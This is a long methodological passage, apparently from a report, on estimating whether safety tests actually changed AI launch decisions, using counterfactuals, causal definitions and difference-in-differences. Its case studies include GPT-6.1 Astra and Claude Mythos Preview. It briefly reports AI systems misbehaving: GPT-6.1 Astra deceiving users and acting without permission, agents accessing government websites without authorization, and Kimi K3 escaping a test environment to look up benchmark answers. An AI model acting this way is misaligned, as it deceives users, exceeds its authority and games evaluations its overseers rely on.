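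Other laws cover some of the people SB 53 leaves out. California's general whistleblower law protects employees in any job who report suspected lawbreaking to the authorities. The European Union's whistleblower rules, which have applied to breaches of its AI Act since August 2, 2026, also protect contractors and former employees, and sometimes people who go public after the authorities fail to act. US federal law protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. That protection now covers Anthropic's staff, and could matter if a company lied to investors about why a launch was late.

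Most of this testimony still won't reach the public. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from public records requests, and from 2027 the attorney general will publish only anonymized totals and summaries. An outsider may learn that employees reported violations without learning which launches the reports were about.

### Ask what happened before asking why

An investigator interviewing an insider should start with what the person saw. They can ask what launch date was on the schedule before the test result arrived, who announced the new date, and which version of the model was ready to ship. These questions are better than "Did the test delay the launch?", which invites the insider to theorize about other people's motives. It also helps to ask how the insider knows each answer, and to interview people separately before they have compared memories.

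Someone who wrote the launch schedule could be a better witness than a more senior person who heard about the delay later. If three people who worked from that schedule separately remember a general release planned for October 6, their accounts are good evidence of the company's plan, even if all three are wrong about why it changed.

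## What would have shipped without the test?

People who worked from a launch schedule can tell an investigator when a model was due, but they can't know whether it would have shipped on time. If a model ships six weeks late after a bad test result, some or all of that delay might have happened anyway.

Statisticians describe this problem using *potential outcomes*. A model has two potential launch dates, one with the test and one without it, and the effect of the test is the gap between them. Only one of the two launches happens, so nobody can measure the gap directly. In a drug trial, researchers estimate the drug's effect by giving it to some patients and a placebo to others and comparing the averages, but a company launches each model only once.

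*Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* (Fearon, 1991) argues that an investigator who can't run an experiment has only two options. One is to find real cases that lacked the supposed cause, such as launches by other developers. The other is to imagine this case without it. A few rules make the second option less arbitrary, though historians have often dismissed it as guesswork.

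### What exactly to remove

People often say that the First World War would not have happened without the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, points out that "without the assassination" could mean several things. The gunman might have missed, killed only the archduke's wife, or never fired, or there might have been no plot. Austria-Hungary could have acted differently in each case.

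"Without the test" is just as vague. Take GPT-6.1 Astra, whose launch OpenAI called off, saying that the model deceived users and acted without their permission. It was worse than its predecessor in both respects, according to Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*. An observer could remove any of these:

- One bad result. If the model had been as honest as its predecessor but still pressed on without permission, the second problem might have stopped the launch by itself.
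- Both bad results. If the model had behaved well, an October launch looks much more likely.
- One test. The model is then exactly as deceptive as before, but OpenAI has one fewer way of noticing. Another test might have caught the problem, or staff might have run into it while using the model.
- The whole testing program. OpenAI would then probably have trained a different model, since developers use early test results to adjust the training.

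To find out whether leaders acted on the findings, an observer should ask what would have shipped if the test had produced different results. Asking what would have shipped without the test is better for judging whether it was worth running. Asking what would have shipped without the whole testing program would show the combined effect of all the company's testing, but this is by far the hardest of the three to estimate.

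The outcome also has to be defined carefully. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, called the GPT-6.1 decision a delay, while Zeff wrote that OpenAI was scrapping the release. The decision was a cancellation if the outcome is whether the public gets GPT-6.1, but it may have been a delay of some weeks if the outcome is when the public gets something better than GPT-6 Astra, because OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. Claude Mythos Preview raises a similar question, because Anthropic publicly released Fable, a version with guardrails, two months after withholding the model, according to Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*.

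### Changing as little as possible

In 1973 the philosopher David Lewis proposed judging what would have happened by looking at the possible worlds most like our own in which the supposed change took place. Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin, who edited a book on counterfactuals in world politics, turned a similar idea into a practical rule they called the "minimal rewrite" of history. Under this rule, the observer changes one thing and leaves everything else alone as far as possible.

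For GPT-6.1 Astra, that means imagining better test results while keeping the other pressures on OpenAI in place. Beaumont reports that the company had paused training of its most advanced models the week before. It had disclosed that some AI agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorization. The observer therefore has to ask whether OpenAI would have launched a well-behaved model under those pressures. One reason to think it would have is that OpenAI launched two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, in the same week as the training pause, as Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

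Changing one thing usually changes others, though. A counterfactual passes Fearon's test, which he takes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, if those other changes would not also have affected the outcome. It doesn't matter whether the event "had to" happen. Fearon expects small causes, such as a particular decision, to pass more easily than big ones, such as nationalism, so a single test score should pass more easily than a company's whole testing program.

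Levy describes a well-known failure in the economic historian Robert Fogel's estimate of how the American economy would have developed without railroads. Fogel assumed that other technologies, including the car, would have taken their place. Jon Elster objected that the technology behind the car would also have made railroads possible, so Fogel couldn't remove railroads and keep the car. An observer who imagines a launch without the developer's testing program but with its jailbreak filters makes a similar mistake if staff could only have built those filters by testing them.

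A rewrite is also more believable if people at the time would have expected it. The plot against Franz Ferdinand was more likely to fail than to succeed, so it is easy to imagine it failing. Likewise, if staff thought a model had an 80% chance of passing a test and it failed, an observer can imagine it passing without changing much else.

Even then, the outcome might have been the same without the test. Some people argue that a Vietcong attack on the American base at Pleiku in 1965 was an important cause of US escalation in Vietnam. But McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, remarked that "Pleikus are like streetcars", meaning that another would have come along soon. Similarly, if one test had missed GPT-6.1 Astra's habit of acting without permission, somebody might have noticed it a few days later. The test would then have affected when OpenAI found the problem, but perhaps not what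 it did about it.

### Evidence about a launch that never happened

Frank Harvey's study of whether Al Gore, as president, would have invaded Iraq is a good example of how to research an alternative history. Harvey examined Gore's beliefs, his likely advisers, public opinion and the failures of American intelligence, and concluded that Gore would probably have gone to war too. Other scholars dispute this, but Harvey supported the argument with a great deal of evidence. An observer of an AI launch can look in several places for evidence of what would have shipped without the test.

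The obvious starting point is the planned launch date. A public date is useful, but an internal schedule is usually better, because a company may announce an optimistic date to impress customers or an early one to hurry its staff. Even a good leak can be imprecise. Zeff reports that OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra "in the coming days or weeks", so a delay measured from that plan could be off by a few weeks.

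Product code and price lists can show what kind of launch the company planned. Engineers have to add a new model to the app's menus and the billing system before customers can use it. If the code offered the model to every subscriber before the test, and the price list had a price for each plan, the company was probably planning a general release. If the code for a new misuse filter was also there before the test, the company didn't create the filter because of the test. But code can sit unused for months, and a price may be a placeholder.

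Contracts with partners can be more informative because they are harder to change. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos* quotes Anthropic's description of early access for "a small set of external customers via a limited research access program". If the terms of that program ended access when the model went on general sale, Anthropic presumably expected to sell it generally when it wrote them.

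In *Counterfactual Evidence for Causal Claims in Case Studies*, Runhardt argues that investigators can't support a causal claim about one case with evidence from that case alone. They also have to draw on other cases, theories or statistics. For a launch, the best source is often the developer's own record. If the developer's last five models came out an average of two weeks late, the next one would probably have been late even without the test.

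Finally, rivals' schedules can affect a launch date. A company that expects a competitor to launch on the 12th may rush to launch on the 10th, or wait until people have stopped talking about the competitor. The observer should consider only what the company's leaders knew or suspected at the time, since they couldn't have reacted to a launch they didn't see coming.

Hindsight can distort how an observer reads all this evidence. Levy cites research finding that people judge an outcome to have been more likely once they know it happened. Someone who knows that a launch was delayed may feel that it was bound to be.

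### A launch that slipped six weeks

In an invented example, a developer plans to launch a model on May 4. A dangerous capability evaluation goes badly, and the model comes out on June 15, six weeks late. The developer's launches usually slip two weeks, and a server shortage added another week, so the test caused at most three weeks of the delay. It may have caused less, because the observer may have missed another cause, such as a bug in the app.

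The subtraction depends on several assumptions:

- The usual slip has nothing to do with safety testing. If one of the usual two weeks comes from routine safety tests, testing as a whole could account for four weeks.
- The delays came one after another. If the server shortage happened during the two weeks when the launch was late anyway, it added nothing, and up to four weeks are left for the test.
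- The test didn't cause the shortage. If the servers were full because staff were repeating the test thousands of times, that week belongs to the test as well.
- The observer measured every slip from the same kind of date. Comparing this launch with its public date and earlier ones with their internal dates would make the subtraction meaningless.
- This launch was typical, apart from the test and the shortage.

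The last assumption is the weakest. Suppose the developer's previous five launches slipped by 0, 1, 2, 2 and 5 weeks, which gives the average of two. Adding a week to each for the servers and subtracting the totals from six leaves 5, 4, 3, 3 or 0 weeks for the test. The average is still three, but "at most three" is no longer right. The observer should report a best guess of three weeks and a range of zero to five.

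The answer also depends on what the observer imagines removing. Suppose the test took two weeks that the plan hadn't allowed for, and fixing the problem took another week. Suppose also that routine safety tests do cause one week of the usual delay.

| What the observer removes | How late the launch would have been | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| The bad result | 5 weeks | 1 week |
| The test | 3 weeks | 3 weeks |
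| The whole testing program | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |

A company could truthfully say that safety testing delayed this launch by four weeks, and a critic could truthfully reply that the bad result delayed it by one. (The last row assumes that the model would have been the same without any testing, which is doubtful.)

### When either cause would have been enough

Subtraction fails completely when two causes cover the same weeks. Suppose a bad test result takes three weeks to fix, and a server shortage lasts for exactly those three weeks. If only one of them had happened, the launch would still have slipped three weeks. Lawyers call this comparison the but-for test, and by that test neither cause delayed the launch, even though at least one of them must have.

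Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published an influential definition of an *actual cause*, meaning a cause of one particular event, in 2001 and updated it in 2005. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) changed it again. All three versions describe a case with variables and equations. For the launch, T is 1 if the test result is bad, S is 1 if there is a server shortage, and D is 1 if the launch slips. Then D = max(T, S) if either cause is enough to delay the launch, and D = min(T, S) if the delay needs both.

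Under the earlier definitions, the observer can imagine that other conditions had been different. If there had been no shortage (S = 0), the launch would have been delayed only because of the bad result, so the result counts as a cause. The shortage counts as a cause by the same reasoning.

The modified definition is stricter because it lets the observer hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. If the observer changes only the test result, the shortage remains and the launch is still delayed. Saving the launch date requires changing both the test result and the shortage, so the two together are the cause and each is only "part of a cause". Halpern's example is a forest fire that either a lightning strike or an arsonist's match would have started.

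The order of events can also matter. In a standard example that Halpern uses, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Most people say Suzy broke the bottle. Now suppose a company's leaders postpone a launch on Monday because of a bad test result, then learn on Thursday of a server shortage that would have forced the same postponement. The test result is like Suzy's rock, and all three definitions can treat it as the cause if the equations include which problem actually led the leaders to move the date.

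| How the causes combine | But-for test | Earlier definitions | Modified definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The delay needed both | Each is a cause | Each is a cause | Each is a cause |
| Either was enough, and they acted together | Neither is a cause | Each is a cause | The two together are the cause |
| Either was enough, but the test result acted first | Neither is a cause | The test result is the cause | The test result is the cause |

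Researchers still use the modified definition, as in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026), but disagree about whether it is right. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) proposes an alternative and quotes critics who found one of the modified definition's results "morally intolerable" because it makes a gang leader the only cause of a victim's death. Halpern doesn't claim to have proved the definition right and thinks one can only show that it is useful. He also shows that adding detail to the equations can change what counts as a cause. If the equations record whether lightning, the match or both started the fire, the lightning and the match each become a full cause.

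By the but-for test, the bad result did not influence the date in the last two rows of the table. But reporting only that would leave out the important possibility that the leaders took the result seriously and acted on it. A better report would read: "The bad result was enough to delay the launch by three weeks, and leaders acted on it. A server shortage would have delayed it just as long."

The two causes often won't account for delays of the same length. If the fix took five weeks and the server shortage lasted three, the test delayed the launch by two weeks. If the observer sees a 60% chance that the shortage would have caused the whole delay and a 40% chance that it would have caused none, there is a 40% chance that the test moved the date. The test may also have changed something other than the date, such as by prompting the developer to add a misuse filter, which a server shortage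 wouldn't do.

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it first gave access to only a handful of business customers so that it could add computing capacity, according to *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups* (Osmonbekov, 2026). A week later, demand was so high that OpenAI stopped selling new subscriptions to its most expensive plan. Anyone who credits safety tests with Astra's limited start would have to show that the shortage of computing capacity wouldn't have limited it anyway.

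The argument about Mythos is similar. Lee (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* that skeptics wondered whether Anthropic limited the model because it couldn't handle the demand, while Anthropic said its motive was purely safety. Both could be right, because even if Anthropic's leaders acted only for safety, a capacity shortage might still have forced the same limit.

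### What developers do because a test is coming

So far, the observer has imagined removing the test around the time someone ran it, but by then the test may already have had most of its effect on the launch.

Suppose a developer knows in January that its next model will face a biology test in June, and that a score above 60% will stop the launch. Staff spend four weeks removing dangerous material from the training data. The model scores 40% and launches on schedule. If we imagine skipping only the test itself in June, it seems to have had no effect, because the same model would have launched on the same day. But if staff had never expected the test, they might have finished four weeks earlier with a model that would have scored 65%. In that case, expecting the test delayed the launch by four weeks and made the model safer, and a comparison that starts in June misses both effects.

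The schedule can hide the influence of testing in the same way. A careful developer might plan three weeks for fixing whatever the tests find. If it uses all three, the model still comes out on time. A less careful developer that plans no time for fixes and launches three weeks late looks more responsive to its tests, although both spent three weeks on fixes.

Anticipation can also make a test look more useful than it was. Halpern discusses a story in which a bodyguard puts an antidote in a man's coffee and an assassin then adds poison. The antidote saves the man's life. But the assassin added the poison only because the antidote was there, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good, so the man would have lived without the antidote too.

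Something similar could happen at an AI company without any bad intentions. Engineers who trust the final safety test to catch mistakes may check their training less carefully. If the test then catches a dangerous model and delays the launch, it looks essential, because removing it in the final week would have let that model ship. But if the engineers had known a year earlier that there would be no test, they might have built a safer model in the first place, and the launch date and the released model might have been much the same.

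To imagine that staff never expected the test, the observer has to change events from the time they first learned about it, which conflicts with the rule of changing as little as possible. Levy warns that predictions about an alternative history become less reliable the further they get from the point of change, because more events can intervene. The observer could therefore give two estimates, a fairly confident one for removing the test shortly before launch and a rougher one for removing it from the beginning.

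Records from training are the best evidence for the rougher estimate. If staff began filtering biology papers out of the data a week after the company adopted a biology threshold, and a planning document gives the threshold as the reason, they probably did it because of the test. Filtering that was already under way two years earlier probably had another cause.

A company could also keep some of its tests secret from the people who train its models. If a model refuses 95% of dangerous requests in the tests the trainers knew about but only 60% in equally difficult secret ones, the trainers probably prepared it for the known tests. Such a gap would show that the known tests changed the model before anyone ran them, but more narrowly than the published score suggests.

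## Can developers without safety frameworks serve as the comparison?

An observer can also follow Fearon's other suggestion and look for real launches that happened without safety testing, rather than imagining one. These are hard to find, but several large developers have never published a safety framework. If companies with frameworks delay or restrict their models more often than other companies do with similar models, the difference estimates the effect of the frameworks and their tests.

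The estimate covers a group of launches, so it can't show which test changed which launch. It also mostly measures the effect of promising in advance to act on test results, because companies without frameworks test their models too. Even so, a good estimate would be a better starting point than a guess for judging a single launch.

### Who had a framework, and when

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more joined later. METR counted twelve published frameworks in March 2025 and still twelve that December. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says the number more than doubled during 2025, so more than half of the twelve must have appeared in the first three months of that year.

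Of the other eight companies that made the Seoul promise, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published nothing, including France's Mistral and China's Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI). IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

The more recent *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, graded nine companies on evidence available by June 3, 2026.

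| Developer | Published framework | What complicates the label |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Since September 2023 | Dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026 |
| Meta | Since early 2025 | Has weakened its pledge to pause |
| xAI | Draft in February 2025, full version that August | No procedure connects its thresholds to launch decisions |
| Z.ai | None by June 2026 | Made the Seoul promise |
| DeepSeek | None by June 2026 | Signed similar Chinese commitments |
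| Moonshot | Probably none by October 2026 | The institute didn't grade it |

DeepSeek is an imperfect example of a company that had promised nothing, because it and 16 other Chinese companies signed those commitments in December 2024, according to Singer (2025). It did not join a second round, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*

Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, is on neither METR's list of twelve companies with safety frameworks nor its list of companies still due to publish one. It may have published a framework in 2026, or have a private one, but there is no sign of either.

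### Comparing changes

Comparing the two groups as they are today would be misleading if the companies with frameworks ("adopters") had always been more careful. Economists often deal with this problem by using *difference-in-differences*, which compares how much each group changed:

effect = (adopters after − adopters before) − (others after − others before)

In an invented example, an observer compares developers that adopted safety frameworks with developers that didn't. For each group, the observer counts how many launches the companies delayed or restricted, out of eight before the adopters published their frameworks and eight afterwards.

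| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 1 in 8 (12.5%) | 4 in 8 (50%) | +37.5 points |
| Others | 1 in 8 (12.5%) | 2 in 8 (25%) | +12.5 points |
| Estimated effect | | | 25 points |

Subtracting the earlier rates removes any lasting difference in caution between the groups. Subtracting the other companies' change removes the effect of anything that influenced all the companies, such as models becoming more dangerous. The remaining difference is the effect of the frameworks only if the adopters' rate would also have risen by 12.5 points without them. Economists call this assumption *parallel trends*, and nobody can check it directly.

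If the assumption holds, the adopters would have restricted about two of their eight later launches without a framework, but they actually restricted four. If frameworks also never make companies restrict less, there is about a 50% chance that the framework caused the restriction on any one of those four launches.

The estimate depends heavily on how the observer classifies individual launches. If the observer decides that one of the adopters' four restricted launches was an ordinary product delay, the estimate falls from 25 points to 12.5. If the observer also finds an overlooked restriction in the other group's later launches, it falls to zero.

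The estimate could also be due to chance. Its rough 95% confidence interval runs from −31 to 81 points, so these launches are compatible with frameworks having no effect, a large effect or a harmful one. If the percentages stayed the same, the observer would need about 41 launches in each of the four cells, or 164 in all, before the interval excluded zero. That number is enough only if the launches are independent, which is doubtful because a few companies with settled habits make most of them.

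### Other reasons for a gap

Cautious companies may be more likely to adopt frameworks. The formula corrects for this if their caution stays constant, but not if it grows. Suppose a company's leaders become worried about bioweapons in the spring, publish a framework in the summer and hold back a model in the autumn. The worry may have caused both decisions. If growing worry alone would have raised the adopters' restricted launches from one to three, the frameworks added only 12.5 points.

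The groups' models also differ in how much harm they can do, and a company whose model can't do much has little reason to restrict it. According to Lawfare, a joint US and UK evaluation found Moonshot's Kimi K3 roughly equal to the best American models of about six months earlier. The gap was especially noticeable in hacking, where The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes weak scores from a model that did well on general benchmarks. An observer who compared K3 with an American model of similar general ability might think Moonshot was careless to release it openly, when K3 was in fact less dangerous.

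Many of the companies without frameworks publish their models' weights. Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, notes that this leaves developers less able to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards. To limit the danger, they have to change the model itself or delay its release. An observer who counts only releases limited to selected customers will therefore find few restrictions among these companies, whether or not frameworks make any difference.

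New laws and incidents bias the comparison when they affect developers with and without safety frameworks unequally, which they often do. For example, the Future of Life Institute reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered the suspension of Claude Fable 5 within days of its public release. Counting this as a restriction by a developer with a framework would wrongly attribute the government's order to Anthropic's framework.

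Chinese developers face different pressures. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that they generally treat safety as compliance with rules, and that the authorities care more about information security and content than about catastrophic misuse. That may be changing. In September 2026 TC260, a national standards committee, issued *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, which warns that AI is making cyberattacks more automated and larger in scale. Although it is called a framework, it is government guidance rather than a developer's promise about its own launches.

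Developers also copy one another. Suppose the other companies' extra restricted launch in the invented example happened only because an adopter had restricted a similar model. Frameworks would then have indirectly caused that restriction too, but the formula subtracts it. Without the copying, the estimate would have been 37.5 points instead of 25.

One company's safeguards might directly affect a rival's model. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would have contained few examples of hacking. The Decoder suggests this as one explanation for K3's weak hacking scores. If so, Anthropic's safeguards made K3 less dangerous, and a comparison of the two companies would miss that benefit.

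Competition can have the opposite effect and make companies with frameworks less willing to wait. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, and some of them cited what competitors might do. If companies without frameworks add to this pressure, their behavior doesn't show what the others would have done if no company had a framework.

Finally, adopters' policies differ widely. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave xAI a D for its safety framework and Z.ai, which hadn't published one, a D−. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* calculated that a company combining the best practices from all twelve frameworks would score 54%, triple the median, which is therefore about 18%. A finding that frameworks had little effect might mean only that most of them are weak.

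### What matching and timing can repair

Matching helps most with differences in capability and access. An observer can pair models that scored about the same on the same test of dangerous capabilities, came out within a few months of each other and reached users in the same way. For example, OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models, so they are a better match for Chinese open-weight models than GPT-6 Astra is.

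Z.ai's GLM-5.3 shows that matching is promising but limited. On August 14, 2026, Z.ai announced that it would delay publishing the model's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. During the delay, the company would strengthen its safety controls and give selected security partners access. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored below both models on a test of exploiting vulnerabilities.

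GPT-5.6 Sol is a fairly close match in hacking ability, and it also began with a limited release. Recording only whether each company restricted its model would show no difference between the developer with a framework and the one without. But Z.ai's restriction was meant to last two weeks, after which anyone could download and modify the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organizations to register before using their most capable models for hacking. A better comparison would record how long each restriction lasts and whom it keeps out.

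Matching can't correct for differences in how cautious companies are, because nobody publishes a measure of how worried a company's leaders are. Launch records from before the frameworks were adopted are more useful. If adopters were already restricting more launches each year, while the other companies weren't, the parallel trends assumption looks doubtful.

It also matters why a company adopted a framework when it did. The wave of frameworks in early 2025 followed a promise made in May 2024, when most of the 2025 models didn't exist yet, so the companies are less likely to have timed their frameworks around a particular dangerous model. California's SB 53 reduces this problem further because it requires large frontier developers to publish frameworks whether or not they are cautious. But the law also requires them to publish launch reports and protects whistleblowers, so a before-and-after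 comparison would measure the combined effect of all these changes.

The early wave has a drawback too, because most of its "before" launches involved much weaker models, which even careful companies had little reason to hold back.

Another check is to look at delays that frameworks shouldn't affect, such as those caused by app bugs. If these rose as much among adopters as safety-related delays did, the adopters may have become slower at launching products in general.

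### Grok 4's missing system card

xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025 without a system card, and published one about six weeks later. Critics reasonably saw this as a failure of transparency, and it may be tempting to use the launch as an example of what happens when testing has no influence.

But the missing card shows only that xAI hadn't published its results. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the company, said at the time that xAI had run dangerous capability evaluations on the model. Those results could have changed the launch without outsiders knowing. Missing cards also aren't limited to companies without frameworks, since OpenAI had a framework when it launched GPT-4.1 without a safety report.

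Secrecy can also bias the comparison. If a company that publishes little delays a model by a month because of a bad test result, an observer will probably record an ordinary launch. If such companies are more common in the group without frameworks, that group will look less responsive to testing than it is.

It isn't clear which group Grok 4 belongs to, because METR's count of twelve frameworks included xAI's, which was still a draft when Grok 4 launched in July 2025. Suppose Grok 4 was one of the other companies' unrestricted launches in the invented example, and the observer moves it to the adopters. The adopters would then have restricted 4 of 9 later launches and the others 2 of 7, so the estimate would drop from 25 points to 16 without any new information about the launches. The observer should decide how to treat draft frameworks before counting the restrictions, to avoid choosing the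 more convenient answer.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own services on October 23, 2026. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* promised the full weights by November 4 and described the model as Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training, the stage that refines a model's skills after its basic training.

To reduce the risk of misuse, Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the training data and from the environments in which the model practiced tasks, while keeping general coding skills. It then measured the effect on an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

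| Model | Score on Moonshot's hacking test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal lowered the model's score by 9.5 points, about a sixth of what it would otherwise have gained over K3. The released model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

Moonshot said it didn't want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Constantin takes "absolute frontier" to mean the most that freely available models can do. On that reading, the scores fit the aim, because the unfiltered model would have beaten DeepSeek's open model and the released one doesn't. Moonshot would then have been following something like a threshold, even without a framework. But there is no public evidence that it chose this limit before seeing the scores.

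If Moonshot trained the unfiltered version first, saw the 90.5% and retrained the model without the material, the test changed what it released. If it decided at the start to remove the material and trained the unfiltered version only for comparison, the 90.5% measured the effect of a decision it had already made. Other findings could have prompted that decision, such as K3's escape from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online, which came to light in August.

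The removal may also have political explanations. A week before the announcement, China proposed banning exports of AI technology that generates malware. The proposal probably came too late to cause the removal, since Moonshot had to prepare the data and train the model first, but the company might have known the rules were coming. The United States had already put pressure on Moonshot in July, when the White House accused it of using banned Nvidia chips, which gave the company a reason to look responsible.

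Whatever the cause, a company that probably had no safety framework made its model worse at hacking before releasing it. Z.ai, which had published no framework by June, delayed releasing a model's weights for a similar reason. If two of the unrestricted launches by companies without frameworks in the invented example had gone like these, that group would also have had 4 restricted launches out of 8, and the estimated effect of frameworks would be zero.

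This doesn't mean the real effect is zero. Two launches that attracted news coverage can't show how often companies without frameworks act this way, and both companies may have been copying their American rivals. But the launches are good evidence that a company can respond to a dangerous capability without first publishing a framework.

### Keeping a promise and changing because of it

Some researchers have asked a simpler question: whether AI companies keep their voluntary promises at all. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed answer. It covers 16 companies that made eight commitments to the US government in 2023 and 2024, including attacking their own models to find weaknesses and protecting model weights from theft.

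They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched for answers in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest through discussion.

| Group | Average score |
|---|---|
| All 16 companies | 53.3% |
| The 6 members of the Frontier Model Forum | 74.4% |
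| The 10 other companies | 40.7% |
| The 7 companies that signed in July 2023 | 69.0% |
| The 8 companies that signed in September 2023 | 44.6% |

OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but that can't be right if eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks.)

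A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company might have kept a promise without publicizing it. That is especially plausible for security, where publishing details could help a thief. Some high scores are also misleading. Companies averaged 92.2% on labeling AI-generated audio and images, partly because those that don't make models that generate audio or images passed automatically.

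An earlier check by *MIT Technology Review* relied instead on the companies' own accounts. Six of the first seven signatories replied. The magazine found progress on testing and on watermarks, which mark content as AI-generated, but less on sharing information. Wang and colleagues say their results largely agree with the magazine's.

The Seoul promise is easier to check because it required companies to publish a safety framework. Twelve of the twenty did so, and AI Frontiers reports that none of the Chinese signatories had kept the promise. It is much harder to check whether companies follow their frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found many of the commitments too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept them.

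Even perfect compliance wouldn't prove that a promise had any effect. All 16 companies in the White House study reported what their models can do, as they had promised. But a company has to describe its product to sell it, so most of them would presumably have done this anyway.

Suppose one company would have met 24 of the 30 criteria without making any promises, and meets 25 after making them. Another would have met 2 and now meets 12. The first scores 83% and the second 40%, even though the promises led the second to meet ten more criteria and the first just one more. The gap between Frontier Model Forum members and other companies is ambiguous in the same way. Membership may have improved the companies' behavior, or companies that already behaved this way may have been more likely to join. Wang and colleagues lean toward the second kind of explanation for the early signers' higher scores,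 suggesting that the commitments fit those companies' business practices better.

The researchers recommend that companies report what they did about each commitment, for example six months after making it, and whether they would have acted differently without it.

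## Why was Claude Mythos Preview withheld?

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026 because, it said, the model could find and exploit serious flaws in software. Skeptics suspected that the company couldn't serve the model to everyone, or that it liked the attention. Anthropic hasn't said what it would have done if the model had been worse at hacking, but outsiders have more evidence than usual, including a leaked draft, a long system card, and Anthropic's treatment of a very similar model two months later.

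### What the tests found

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on February 24. Over the following weeks, according to Anthropic's April announcement, they used it to find thousands of zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's developers. Every major operating system and web browser had some. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. The model found nearly all of these flaws, and worked out how to exploit many of them, without human help.

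The system card adds more controlled tests. On CyberGym, a test of known flaws, Mythos scored 83% and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 67%. The difference was much larger when Anthropic gave the models a collection of crashes from an old version of Firefox and asked them to turn one into a working attack. Opus 4.6 managed this twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos did it reliably. The test left out some of the browser's normal defenses. Outside testers found that Mythos could, on its own, attack at least small company networks with weak security.

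These findings are easier to believe than most results in a system card because other people had to repair the flaws, as the maintainers of OpenBSD and the video software have done. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own code by June.

In the card, Anthropic describes the hacking results and then writes that it chose the limited release "based on these findings". Elsewhere it attributes the decision "largely" to the model's hacking abilities, so it may have had other reasons that it doesn't name.

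Removing any single test would probably not have changed the decision, since staff were finding flaws in real software anyway. It is more useful to ask what Anthropic would have done with a model that hadn't made this leap. The closest real example is Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released to everyone in February. It could also find unknown flaws, and it had no safeguards that blocked hacking requests. But Opus 4.6 was both less dangerous and cheaper to run, so its release doesn't show whether danger or cost led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview.

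### The footnote

A footnote in the card states that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Under that policy, which Anthropic had revised six weeks earlier, the company assessed four risks: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned models and automated research. It concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. The card covered hacking in a separate section, outside the policy assessment.

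Critics can take the footnote as proof that the policy was too weak to stop a dangerous release, but it could also mean that the policy covered different dangers. Either way, the influence Anthropic claims for its tests came from what they found, not from a threshold the company had set in advance.

A test can influence a launch without a threshold, so the footnote doesn't contradict Anthropic's explanation. Anthropic also had one less motive to use testing to ratify a decision it had already made, because no rule required it to produce a reason for restricting the model. But without a threshold, nobody can say which result would have led to a general release, or check the decision against a promise. Anthropic was free to weigh hacking, cost and publicity however it liked.

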